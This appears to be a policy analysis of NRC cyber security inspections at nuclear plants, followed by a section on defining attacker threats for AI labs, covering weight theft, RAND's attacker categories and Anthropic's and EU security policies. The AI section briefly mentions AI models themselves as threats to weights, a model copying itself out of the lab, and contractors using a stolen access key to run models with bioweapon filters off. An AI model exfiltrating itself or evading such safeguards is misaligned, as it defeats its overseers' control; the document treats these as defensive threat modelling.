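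### What inspectors check on site

For the first three and a half days, the team walks through the plant, interviews staff and discusses possible problems with the licensee. It has to cover three areas:

- **Monitoring.** Inspectors check that the licensee carries out its regular reviews of whether its controls are still in place and how well they work. They also check how it deals with newly reported software flaws.
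- **Defence in depth.** They compare the network's boundaries with the cyber security plan, and check who can log in to devices and how staff control laptops and memory sticks. They also confirm that the licensee can still detect attacks, respond and recover.
- **Configuration changes.** They check that staff assessed each change before making it, including its effect on connected devices. For new equipment, they look at the security terms in the supplier's contract and at how the licensee tested and stored the device before installing it.

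At the pump controller, an inspector might check that the unused ports are disabled and compare the installed software with the licensee's records.

Inspectors may also examine a sample of corrective actions to see whether the licensee recorded earlier problems, evaluated them properly and fixed them. Another area, which covers training, incident response and changes to the plan, is optional. It includes a check on whether the licensee has tested its incident response in the past 12 months, so a team can complete an inspection without making that check.

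The team settles its findings over the rest of the fourth day and the morning of the fifth, then presents them to the licensee at an exit meeting.

### The review forum and the report

The findings can still change after the exit meeting. After every cyber inspection, the NRC holds a Cyber Security Issues Forum, an internal meeting meant to keep decisions consistent between plants. The inspection team and its branch chief must attend, along with staff from the NRC's cyber security branch and a representative of each of the other three regions. The region that did the inspection can then clarify a finding, change its severity or overturn it. The NRC issues the inspection report within 45 days of the end of the inspection, which is normally the last day on site.

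### How a deficiency becomes a finding

An inspector who sees a problem must first decide whether it is a performance deficiency. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), it is one if the licensee failed to meet a requirement or a self-imposed standard, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem.

The deficiency is the licensee's mistake, not the condition that resulted. If a technician infects a controller with an unscanned memory stick, the deficiency is the failure to scan the stick. A serious weakness may therefore produce no finding. If an attacker got in through an unknown flaw even though staff had done everything the plan required, there would probably be no deficiency to rate.

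Inspectors then decide whether the deficiency is minor. Since May 18, 2026, they have used a set of questions in the NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), a document the agency previously kept restricted. A deficiency is more than minor in any of these cases:

- A security control was missing, weakened or failed, and this substantially reduced the layers of protection around a device.
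- The licensee needed other measures to make up for the problem, but they were missing or inadequate.
- Several controls failed on one device, or one failed control affected several devices, and nothing else substantially limited the effect.

For example, forgetting to change the passwords on one or two devices in a single cycle is probably minor if the licensee otherwise manages passwords properly, but missing the same device for several cycles is more than minor.

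A more-than-minor deficiency becomes an inspection finding. Licensees must also correct minor violations, but inspection reports do not routinely mention them, according to guidance from the NRC (2023). Inspectors can drop an issue if the requirement is ambiguous, settling the question would take considerable effort, and the issue could not receive more than the lowest rating.

### Rating a finding

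The NRC rates findings green, white, yellow or red, from least to most significant. To rate a cyber finding, inspectors work out whether the deficiency would let an attacker harm a safety, security or emergency preparedness (SSEP) function. They do not estimate how likely an attack is.

Suppose technicians update the pump controller from memory sticks, and the machine that scans the sticks has not received information about new malware for six months. The deficiency is more than minor because many devices rely on the scanner. Inspectors then go through four steps:

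1. **Pathway.** An attacker could reach the controller on a memory stick, because the scanner might miss recent malware.
2. **Vulnerability.** The controller runs old software with known flaws that the malware could exploit.
3. **Detection and response.** Staff compare the controller's program with an approved copy after each update, but the malware could stop the pump before they finish.
4. **Mitigation.** Operators could start another pump, but not before the equipment it cools overheated.

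If the licensee's protections would prevent the harm at any of these steps, the finding is green. Here they would not prevent it, so the rating depends on the consequences. The table combines examples from the cyber process with the general thresholds in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026).

| Rating | Increase in core damage frequency per year | What an attack could do to safety systems |
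|---|---|---|
| Green (very low) | Up to 10⁻⁶ | No harm to a safety function |
| White (low) | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Disable one risk-significant system |
| Yellow (moderate) | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Disable two risk-significant systems, or stop the reactor protection system from working |
| Red (high) | Above 10⁻⁴ | Disable three or more risk-significant systems, or cause a total power loss that prevents safe shutdown |

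The finding is white if the pump's failure would disable one risk-significant system. Inspectors normally reach this rating by answering questions about consequences, but analysts can do a more detailed calculation if the rating seems wrong. If they treated the controller as failed for all six months, the yearly increase would be half its Birnbaum value, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is still white. If the scanner had been out of date for only one month, the increase would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is green.

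Two features of the process can make a weakness look less serious than it is. A weakness that could at most shut down the reactor is rated green unless an attack has actually caused a shutdown. Inspectors are also not allowed to combine several deficiencies into one finding with a higher rating, although an attacker could exploit them together. The four steps only partly correct for this by considering the licensee's other defences.

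The NRC rates deficiencies that affect security functions using its process for physical security. It rates those that affect emergency functions green unless a cyber attack has disabled the function during a real emergency or an exercise.

### What each rating triggers

A licensee has to correct the violation behind a green finding, but the NRC can usually close the matter without a formal notice of violation. If a finding might be white or higher, a panel of NRC managers reviews it and gives a preliminary rating. The licensee can respond in writing or at a conference before the rating becomes final, and can appeal afterwards. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

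White, yellow and red findings can also increase the NRC's oversight of the whole plant, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency places each reactor in one of five performance categories. The second brings extra inspection and follow-up on corrective action. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reported that five of 95 reactors were in this category for 2025. A single white finding can put a reactor there. In July 2026, a white finding about a poorly maintained emergency pump moved the V.C. Summer plant into the second category, according to *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (Marlin, 2026), a post on an industry forum.

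More serious findings can lead to higher categories and closer oversight. The NRC revised the criteria for the second, third and fourth categories on May 14, 2026 (*Change Notice 26-022*), so older descriptions of these consequences may be out of date.

### The performance testing option

A licensee can shorten the inspection by showing how its defences perform in a simulated cyber attack. It builds a virtual copy of the plant's network, runs the attack on the copy and records the results. NRC inspectors watch a test at least 120 days before their week on site. They accept it if the copy reasonably matches the real network and the attack is a realistic challenge. Several plants can share a test facility if the licensee shows that the test represents each plant's network.

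A successful test can completely replace three checks:

- whether the licensee monitors its controls
- whether it has analysed how effective they are
- whether its network design still lets it detect, respond to and recover from an attack

The test can also replace parts of the checks on network boundaries, user access and changes to equipment, depending on what it covered. Inspectors still have to look at portable media and the supply chain. If the test is not convincing, they do more work on site.

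The option cuts the budget from about 70 hours to about 45. The shorter budget appears to include up to 15 hours for watching the test, which would leave about 30 for everything else.

Licensees must correct any problems the test reveals, but the NRC leaves these problems out of the inspection report because it regards them as part of normal self-monitoring. This gives licensees a reason to test their defences hard, since finding a weakness does not count against them. It also means the public cannot tell from the report how well the defences performed.

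A licensee can also volunteer statistics, such as how many unauthorised memory sticks staff connected to CDAs. These help inspectors prepare but do not reduce the hours of inspection.

### How the test differs from an armed exercise

Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) explains that the mock attackers in the NRC's armed exercises have to match the design basis threat (DBT). The cyber procedure has no equivalent requirement and does not specify how skilled the simulated attacker must be, how long the attack should last, or whether the attacker has inside help. A plant tested by a team of experts and a plant tested with standard malware could both qualify for the shorter inspection if inspectors considered the tests realistic.

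A successful test can replace the inspectors' check on the licensee's effectiveness analysis, which is supposed to confirm that the licensee's controls protect CDAs against cyber attacks up to and including the DBT. But nobody has to show that the simulated attacker was as capable as the one in the DBT.

The cyber test also targets a copy of the network, whereas in an armed exercise the plant's own guards defend the real site. A copy avoids the risk of disrupting a running reactor, but it may leave out connections that the licensee does not know about. Armed exercises are compulsory, while a licensee can decline the cyber test and have an ordinary inspection, which involves no simulated attack.

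The test still provides evidence that documents cannot, such as whether an alarm goes off and how quickly staff respond. Inspectors can also reject an attack that is too easy. But they can conclude at most that the defences stopped a realistic attack, not that the plant would defeat the DBT adversary.

In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that would make armed exercises more like the cyber test. Licensees could develop the attack scenario themselves, subject to NRC approval, and the agency would stop labelling the outcome "effective" or "ineffective".

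## What the inspections found, 2013 to 2026

The NRC has inspected cyber security at nuclear plants in three phases since 2013. Inspectors have found hundreds of deficiencies, and in 2024 and 2025 they gave nearly all their findings the lowest significance rating, green. The number of findings has fallen since routine inspections began in 2022. But the NRC has also changed how it inspects, so the fall is weak evidence that plants have become more secure.

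### Milestones 1 to 7, 2013 to 2015

The first inspections covered the seven interim milestones that licensees had to reach before completing their programmes. Inspectors looked only at equipment in target sets, whose loss could damage the reactor core or spent fuel. By December 2013 they had carried out 21 inspections, each involving two weeks on site and about 64 hours of work, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Cyber Security Inspection Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014).

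An NRC cyber security specialist, Lawson-Jenkins, in *Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cybersecurity Inspections of Nuclear Power Plants*, described four common difficulties:

- **Identifying assets.** Licensees needed to know what hardware and software each device contained. They also had to consider indirect routes to it, such as test tools or malware on a supplier's website.
- **Selecting controls.** With so many critical digital assets to protect, licensees needed a quicker way to decide which controls each one required.
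- **Portable media.** Licensees needed a clearer definition of portable media and a safe procedure for copying a supplier's files onto a memory stick.
- **Judging effectiveness.** Licensees needed a way to show that several controls together achieved a result, such as protecting a device from malware.

Lawson-Jenkins presented all four as areas that needed better guidance. The NRC Office of the Inspector General similarly heard in 2014 that some of the problems arose because the industry's guidance did not match the NRC's, or because licensees had misunderstood technical definitions.

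The NRC therefore used its enforcement discretion to excuse violations that licensees had committed in good faith. It sent every cyber finding to an internal forum, partly to check that inspectors were using this discretion properly. Excusing honest mistakes was fair while the rule was new, but it makes the early record a poor baseline. The 2014 audit does not give the number of violations that the NRC found or excused, their ratings or any penalties.

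In December 2016 the NRC held a meeting to review this phase. One participant complained that some inspectors had taken a "zero-risk approach", according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Summary Regarding Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cyber Security Inspections*. The agency replied that it was training all its cyber inspectors for the next phase and would send headquarters staff to join inspections.

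Another participant asked whether anyone had tried to hack the plants. Industry representatives said companies had not hired contractors to try, but their own IT departments ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. The NRC had not simulated any cyber attacks but said it might in future. The first phase therefore showed whether licensees had reached the milestones but did not test whether their defences would stop an attacker.

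### Full implementation, 2017 to 2021

The next phase covered each licensee's whole programme. Teams of two inspectors and two contractors again spent two weeks on site. By the end of March 2019 they had inspected 24 of the 57 licensees, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). The NRC had planned to finish the inspections in 2020 but finished them in July 2021.

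All 18 inspections in 2018 fell outside the NRC's estimated range of hours. Twelve took longer, four of them by more than 30 per cent, and six took less time. The hours depended partly on how well the licensee had prepared and documented its programme. Inspectors also found that some licensees had explained their alternative controls poorly.

The auditors interviewed staff, reviewed inspection data and watched inspection teams at three plants. They concluded that the inspections "generally provide reasonable assurance" that licensees protect their computers adequately. They also found that the inspections mostly checked compliance, by confirming that the required parts of a programme existed and worked together. Passing such an inspection is good evidence that a licensee built the programme it had promised, but weaker evidence that the programme would stop a capable attacker. The audit does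 not give the number of violations, their ratings or any penalties.

### Routine inspections since 2022

In 2022 the NRC added cyber security to its routine inspections, at first every two years. From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors identified 339 performance deficiencies, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's June 2026 audit. Cyber security has produced more findings than any other security area since these inspections began.

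The deficiencies involved 73 different controls, about half of the 147 in the industry's catalog, so they were not confined to a few difficult requirements. The auditors sorted the deficiencies by contributing factor, such as training, documentation and complacency, but did not publish a list of the 73 controls.

The NRC publishes yearly totals for power plants. The table uses the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 and *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025.

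| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber inspections | 27 | 26 |
| Cyber findings | 56 | 41 |
| Cyber findings per inspection | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Findings in all other security areas | 65 | 20 |
| Cyber findings as a share of the total | 46% | 67% |

These figures suggest that there were many more cyber findings in 2022 and 2023 than in 2024 and 2025. The findings for 2024 and 2025 add up to 97, which leaves at least 242 of the 339 deficiencies for the first two years. This holds only if the auditors and the NRC counted the same things, and the auditors may have included minor deficiencies, which do not count as findings.

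The NRC does not publish separate ratings for cyber findings, but the minimum number of green ones can be calculated from the totals. In 2024, 115 of the 121 findings in all security areas were green. Even if the other six were all cyber findings, 50 of the 56 cyber findings would have been green. The same calculation for 2025 gives at least 37 of 41.

In both 2024 and 2025, two findings led to escalated enforcement, the NRC's response to more serious violations. One of the 2024 findings was rated above green. The NRC handled the other on its separate scale of severity levels, which it uses for violations such as those that are deliberate or interfere with its oversight. Both 2025 cases were violations on that scale, and no finding that year was rated above green. The public reports do not show whether any of the four cases concerned cyber security, and they mention no fine for a cyber violation,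 but the NRC keeps the details of individual findings in a restricted annex.

A green finding does not prove that a plant's defences work. Between 2018 and 2025, the NRC judged eight armed exercises "ineffective", meaning that the licensee had failed to carry out its protective strategy effectively against the mock attackers. All eight resulted in green findings. The exercise results do provide a separate measure of performance. In 2025, 30 of 33 exercises were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC has no comparable results for simulated cyber attacks across all plants.

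### The 2014, 2019 and 2026 audits

The three audits reached broadly favourable conclusions, but they asked different questions.

| Audit | Question | Conclusion | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Is the inspection programme adequate? | It has adequate management controls | None |
| 2019 | Do inspections provide reasonable assurance that plants protect their computers? | Generally yes | Two |
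| 2026 | Is the programme robust and able to adapt to new threats? | Yes, but it has inefficiencies | Nine |

In 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General defined a "robust" inspection programme as one with qualified inspectors, efficient and effective processes, and enough resources. It defined an "adaptive" programme as one that changes with its environment, and cited the NRC's use of outside experts and lessons from past inspections. Both definitions describe how the NRC runs its inspections, so a programme could meet them even if nobody knew how well the plants would resist an attack.

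The 2019 audit came closest to that problem by recommending performance measures, such as test results or analysis of computer logs, to show whether a licensee's programme still worked. The auditors noted that many licensees already had tools that monitored their networks' boundaries, antivirus programs and software fixes. The NRC had not developed such measures, partly because plants mix old and new control equipment. It also had to confirm that every licensee met the rule before it could change the inspections.

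In September 2021 the NRC issued a new inspection procedure that let licensees submit performance statistics and test results (NRC, *Staff Response Update to the Office of the Inspector General’s Audit*, 2021). The Inspector General accepted this and closed the audit recommendation five days later (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Status of Recommendations*, 2021).

That solved only part of the problem, because licensees can still choose whether to submit the evidence. If one licensee reports how quickly it detected a simulated attack and another reports nothing, the NRC cannot compare them or calculate a trend for all plants. In physical security, by contrast, licensees report the availability of their intrusion detection systems every quarter, and the NRC compares the results with fixed thresholds. The 2026 audit recommended clearer methods for judging whether controls work, but not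 a standard measure that every plant would have to report.

### Unclear guidance in the 2026 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found the guidance on judging controls unclear. Its auditors saw the effect in August 2025, when they watched an inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. The inspectors and the licensee repeatedly discussed how to evaluate particular controls, and the inspectors judged some of them differently than the licensee had expected. Inspectors also told the auditors they wanted more examples of past decisions. The NRC had not updated its published examples of minor issues since November 2023.

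This finding is compatible with the auditors' definition of a robust programme, but it makes the total of 339 deficiencies harder to interpret. If two inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same control, the total depends partly on who did the inspections. The forum that reviews findings from every plant should reduce these differences, but it can only discuss problems that inspectors bring to it, so it may not correct an inspector who was too lenient.

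The NRC partly agreed with the recommendation to clarify its guidance, but replied in July 2026 that it had deliberately not set specific criteria for the controls, to give licensees flexibility. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, a web page that tracks the agency's responses, gives September 30, 2027 as the target date for a review of consistency, which the NRC will base on the first 18 months of its new inspection cycle. The NRC also expects the screening questions it introduced in 2026 to make decisions more consistent.

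Flexibility is useful when plants have different equipment, but inspectors can still write down their interpretations. The NRC could, for instance, publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable password controls and still accept an equally good alternative. The new screening questions help inspectors decide how serious a deficiency is, but they help less in deciding whether a control is good enough.

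The auditors also found problems with the NRC's requests for documents. Of 109 initial requests, 64 per cent went out less than the standard 120 days before the visit, and 46 per cent gave the licensee less than the full 36 days to reply. Some allowed as little as eight days. Nine of 11 licensees surveyed said the initial request included unnecessary or repeated items. The NRC shortened the request and added clear deadlines in February 2026, and the Inspector General closed the related recommendation.

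### The 24 qualified inspectors

All three audits raised concerns about expertise. In 2014 the NRC had allocated the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff to cyber inspections across its four regions, and funding problems had helped delay a formal training programme. By March 2019, 26 per cent of staff in the regional divisions that carried out the inspections were eligible to retire, and none of the NRC's full-time staff had technical expertise comparable to its contractors'.

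By 2026 the NRC had 24 qualified cyber inspectors with an average of about three years' experience. Some had more than six years, but eight had less than one. The inspectors also cover other subjects, such as fire protection and electrical systems. To remain qualified, each must take part in at least one cyber inspection every three years and attend an annual meeting.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found this requirement too limited to keep inspectors' knowledge current. The NRC's contract with its outside experts provided for quarterly training, but the agency had not asked them to develop it. The NRC later said that a government furlough had forced it to cancel the 2025 annual meeting, and that budget cuts in 2027 and 2028 would limit further training by contractors. It agreed to record future meetings for inspectors who miss them.

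Experience matters more when the guidance is vague, because an inspector then has to judge, for instance, whether a network sensor makes up for missing software on a controller.

### From two-yearly to three-yearly inspections

In 2026 the NRC began inspecting each plant's cyber security every three years instead of every two, which reduces inspections from 27 a year to 19. It also cut the number of contractors on each team from two to one. Since July 2025 inspectors have generally examined only the minimum number of systems.

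The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made these changes in response to a law and an executive order. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to make its oversight more efficient. The May 2025 executive order, as quoted by the commission, directed it to revise its reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

Reducing the number of inspections from 27 to 19 a year, at 70 hours each, would cut the annual total from 1,890 hours to 1,330, or by about 30 per cent. Inspectors would also get less practice. With two inspectors on each team, each of the 24 inspectors would average about 1.6 inspections a year instead of 2.25.

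The case for the change is reasonable. Inspectors told the auditors that most licensees had not significantly changed their programmes since 2021, and recent findings were nearly all green. Preparing for an inspection also takes time from people who could be fixing equipment. A longer interval between inspections could give contractors more time to train inspectors.

The disadvantage is that weaknesses may last longer. If a weakness appears at a random time between inspections, the average wait until the next inspection rises from 12 months to 18, and that inspection may not cover the affected system. The auditors also found that new issues kept emerging at each site, which suggests that there were still problems to find.

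Within about six months, the NRC changed the inspection interval, the team size and the number of systems examined, so it will be hard to tell which change caused any difference in the results. The NRC could have tested the new schedule by moving half the plants to it first and comparing the two groups.

### Why the number of findings fell

The NRC expects cyber findings to decrease as licensees' programmes mature. Maturing programmes probably explain some of the fall, since licensees have to correct the problems that inspectors find and can learn from other plants' mistakes.

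But findings in the other security areas fell by 69 per cent from 2024 to 2025, compared with 27 per cent for cyber security. Programmes for guards, fences and access control are much older, so they are unlikely to have matured in one year. Something that affected every kind of security inspection is a better explanation for much of that fall. The NRC partly attributes the lower total to its shift towards more "risk-informed, performance-based" inspection. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 also reduced the number of security inspections, but it cannot explain much of the fall in cyber findings because the NRC completed only one fewer cyber inspection than in 2024.

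Lighter inspection can reduce the number of findings. Suppose inspectors check 100 controls at a plant and find four deficient, then check 50 at the next inspection and find two deficient. The number of findings has halved, but four per cent of the controls checked were deficient both times.

Licensees may also have learned to produce better paperwork. A licensee that writes a better explanation of an alternative control can avoid a deficiency without changing the device. Staff need good records to maintain the equipment, but better records do not necessarily make an attack harder.

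More detailed data could help separate these explanations:

- **Controls checked and hours worked.** If the number of deficiencies per control checked also fell, lighter inspection could not be the whole explanation. The NRC would need accurate records of hours. The auditors found one inspection with only 14 hours recorded, and an inspector had charged 29 hours to the wrong account.
- **Type of deficiency.** The NRC could count missing explanations separately from technical faults, such as an open port. If only the missing explanations became rarer, licensees would mainly have improved their paperwork.
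- **Repeated inspections.** Two teams could inspect the same systems without seeing each other's results. If they often disagreed, a change in the number of findings might reflect a change of inspectors.
- **Repeated attacks.** Testers with a fixed budget and set of tools could attack copies of the networks at randomly chosen plants every few years. The NRC could record how often they succeeded and how long staff took to notice.

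Only the repeated attacks would measure security directly. The plants would have to be chosen at random because volunteers may have better defences than the rest. Random selection would also help with ordinary inspections, where teams favour recently changed systems. Those systems may have more problems than others, so the usual number of findings does not show how common deficiencies are across a plant.

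The NRC's consistency review could supply some of this evidence, but the 18 months it covers include May 2026, when the agency changed its test for a more-than-minor deficiency. To compare findings from before and after that date, reviewers would have to apply the new test to the older cases. Otherwise, a further fall in findings might reflect only the change of test.

### The 2017 intrusion at Wolf Creek

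A real attack can provide evidence that an inspection cannot. In 2017 hackers broke into the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. In an indictment made public in March 2022, the US Department of Justice accused three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service of carrying out the intrusion as part of a campaign that used fraudulent emails to get into energy companies' networks. The operator said the intrusion had not affected operations, because the plant's control systems were separate from the business network.

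The hackers broke into the company because employees failed to recognise a fraudulent email, the business network failed to keep an intruder out, or both. The cyber security rule does not name the business network, and NRC inspections concentrate on the systems behind it. An inspection shortly before the attack might therefore have found no deficiency in the plant's protected systems.

It is less clear whether the attack tested the boundary between the business network and the plant. The intruders did not disrupt the plant, but that could be because the boundary was effective, because they never tried to cross it, or because they wanted only information. Investigators would need records of any attempts to reach the plant's network, and of what stopped them, to tell which explanation is right.

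The intrusion did not test the defences deeper inside the plant either. There is no public evidence that the attackers put malware on a technician's laptop, tampered with a supplier's update or sent commands to a controller. Operators did not have to recognise false readings or recover a safety system. The Wolf Creek intrusion is therefore good evidence that a capable attacker was interested in a US nuclear operator and could get into its office computers, but it shows little about how well the controls NRC inspectors check would work against that attacker.

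## Writing a cyber adversary statement for an AI lab

An AI lab's most valuable asset is usually a file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief would need only enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent for every 750 words. The lab could not monitor the thief's copy or restrict its use.

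### Theft that leaves the original in place

The NRC's design basis threat (DBT) for theft concerns material that a thief has to carry away, so staff can notice that it is missing. A thief can steal an AI model by copying its files, which leaves the originals in place. Unless its logs record the copying, the lab may not learn of the theft until somebody uses the model openly, and it may never find out.

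Recovery also helps a lab less than it helps a nuclear plant. Plant staff can restore a pump controller after an attack, but a lab can't retrieve every copy of stolen weights. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes, which gives a lab some protection against theft. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A lab that limits outgoing traffic may have time to notice and stop the theft.

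Research techniques are harder to protect than model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that some techniques could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They consider it reasonable for a lab to protect its weights and techniques to different levels, so the lab might need a separate adversary statement for each.

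Attackers can also do harm without copying the weights. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, so an adversary statement that covered only weight theft would have missed this incident.

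### Foreign governments and the lab's duty

The NRC limits the adversary that a nuclear plant must defend against, based on what private guards can stop and on the exemption for enemies of the United States in 10 CFR 50.13. Similar limits at an AI lab could exclude foreign intelligence services, which have the most money and staff. RAND notes that discussions about commercial companies often leave out high-priority government operations, but argues that AI labs need to consider them because the labs' models may matter to national security.

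The NRC's reason for its limit does not apply well to computers. Private guards cannot have missiles, but a company can buy the same one-way network devices as a government. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that would protect the AI models running in them, even from the most advanced states. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology. But the design restricts outside connections, software changes and physical access so heavily that RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also calls for prototypes, so the design has not yet been proven against real attackers.

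Some measures require a government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard staff vetting among the measures for the highest levels of protection, and warn that labs may not be able to achieve some of them alone. A lab also cannot lawfully spy on a foreign intelligence service to learn its plans.

A government could take responsibility for every attacker above a set capability, as the IAEA recommends for nuclear facilities. This would divide responsibility clearly in principle, but a government cannot respond to a theft that nobody has noticed, so it would have to help earlier, through vetting, warnings and tests of the lab's defences.

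Dividing the duty by task would be more practical. The lab would take every measure that works regardless of who the attacker is, such as isolating the weights and limiting outgoing traffic. The government would provide what a company cannot. If their combined measures could not stop a likely attacker, the remaining option would be to delay training the model.

### Attackers in Anthropic's policy and the EU code

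Some labs publish voluntary policies that tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an unusually specific list of attackers. The list is part of ASL-3, a security standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard that month, to Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

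The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no such list. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry.

AI companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a company that follows the code must specify the attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including insiders.

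| Statement | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Politically motivated hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees who pose a basic risk, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources; sophisticated insiders and those working for a state |
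| Anthropic's industry recommendation for models that could automate AI research, July 2026 | Teams backed by leading states, insiders with the highest access, and AI models themselves | For theft of weights, companies and governments bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime |
| EU code, July 2025 | Attackers the company specifies, including insiders | Depends on the company's own statement |

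In 2025, Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers for a different reason than the NRC would have. It expected tests to confirm that a stolen model would not make these attackers much more dangerous, since they already had great resources. This reasoning is plausible for a government that keeps the model to itself, but less convincing if the government loses control of its copy or gives it to a weaker group.

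The exclusion of sophisticated insiders has a similar weakness. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse the model dangerously because someone found a way around its safeguards than because someone stole it. But one employee who published the weights online would make them available to everyone. The NRC's DBT includes insiders who actively help the attackers.

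The 2025 policy required protection against theft by state-level adversaries for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic only recommends that level of protection and says it cannot commit to it unilaterally. Anthropic explains that if one company paused for safety, less careful competitors might set the pace. According to AiNews, Anthropic had acknowledged in earlier versions that one company might not be able to defend against states. Both are good reasons to involve governments, but until a government accepts the duty to stop state attackers, nobody outside the lab can hold anyone responsible for it.

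The 2026 recommendation also excludes some attackers based on who they are, so labs would not have to treat members of a credible safety regime as threats to each other's weights. However, as with Stuxnet, investigators may not know who carried out an attack until years later. A lab that relaxed its defences because it trusted another member would also become easier for everyone else to attack.

The EU code leaves the most important decision, how to describe the attacker, to the AI company. Unlike a nuclear licensee, the company could therefore choose an attacker it already knows how to stop. The code does require some measures against insiders, including background checks for people who could read or change unreleased weights. It also calls for isolated testing environments to reduce the risk that a model will copy itself out of the lab.

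### RAND's five attacker categories

RAND's 2024 report includes attacker categories that labs and regulators could both use. RAND developed them with experts from government, the security industry and AI labs, and interviewed 32 experts for the report as a whole. Each category describes the largest operation it covers.

| Category | Team | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
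| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skills | Several days | $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| 3. Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; only the insider has access |
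| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as intercepted communications |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

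RAND matches each category to a security level. A lab at level 4 can probably stop most operations in category 4. For level 5, RAND says only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most category 5 operations.

RAND has not changed the five definitions since 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them in July 2026 when extending the method to research techniques. They listed 44 ways to steal such techniques, six of which were new.

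The categories also show a problem with Anthropic's 2026 recommendation. Anthropic wants labs to make a strong case that stolen weights would not make even teams backed by leading states much more dangerous. It expects this to require security at roughly RAND's level 4, but a leading state could make the theft a top priority and mount a category 5 operation.

### Testing the categories against the nuclear difficulties

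RAND's categories improve on the nuclear capability scales by also giving amounts of time, money and staff, whereas the IAEA's model DBT mostly names kinds of skill. These amounts generally rise together, so RAND's ranking is clearer than the one in Sandia's matrix.

Insiders are the main exception. A senior researcher with a grudge has no team or hacking infrastructure but may already have access to the weights. RAND puts insiders in category 3 because it thinks robust protection against them takes about as much investment as protection against ten outside professionals. It adds that the measures needed for each only partly overlap, so a lab that spends this much on stopping outsiders could still be vulnerable to insiders.

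The top two categories are also very far apart. The budget rises from $10 million in category 4 to $1 billion in category 5, so a $50 million operation would exceed category 4 but cost only a twentieth of the category 5 limit. RAND calls the categories thresholds on a continuum, and a regulator could add another between these two.

The other nuclear difficulties remain to varying degrees:

- A budget does not show which software flaws an attacker knows about.
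- The outside teams in the first three categories start without access to the lab. An attacker who broke in last year and left a program behind does not fit that description.
- Each budget covers one operation. But RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 category 4 operations a year, so one government could attack several labs and their suppliers at the same time.

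Realistic exercises are easier at a lab than at a reactor. Ten professionals with several months and $1 million could try to steal a decoy file, and nobody would be in danger if they succeeded. They would imitate category 3 fairly well, although if they failed, a similar team might still succeed. Category 4 would be harder to imitate, because testers cannot intercept communications as a state can.

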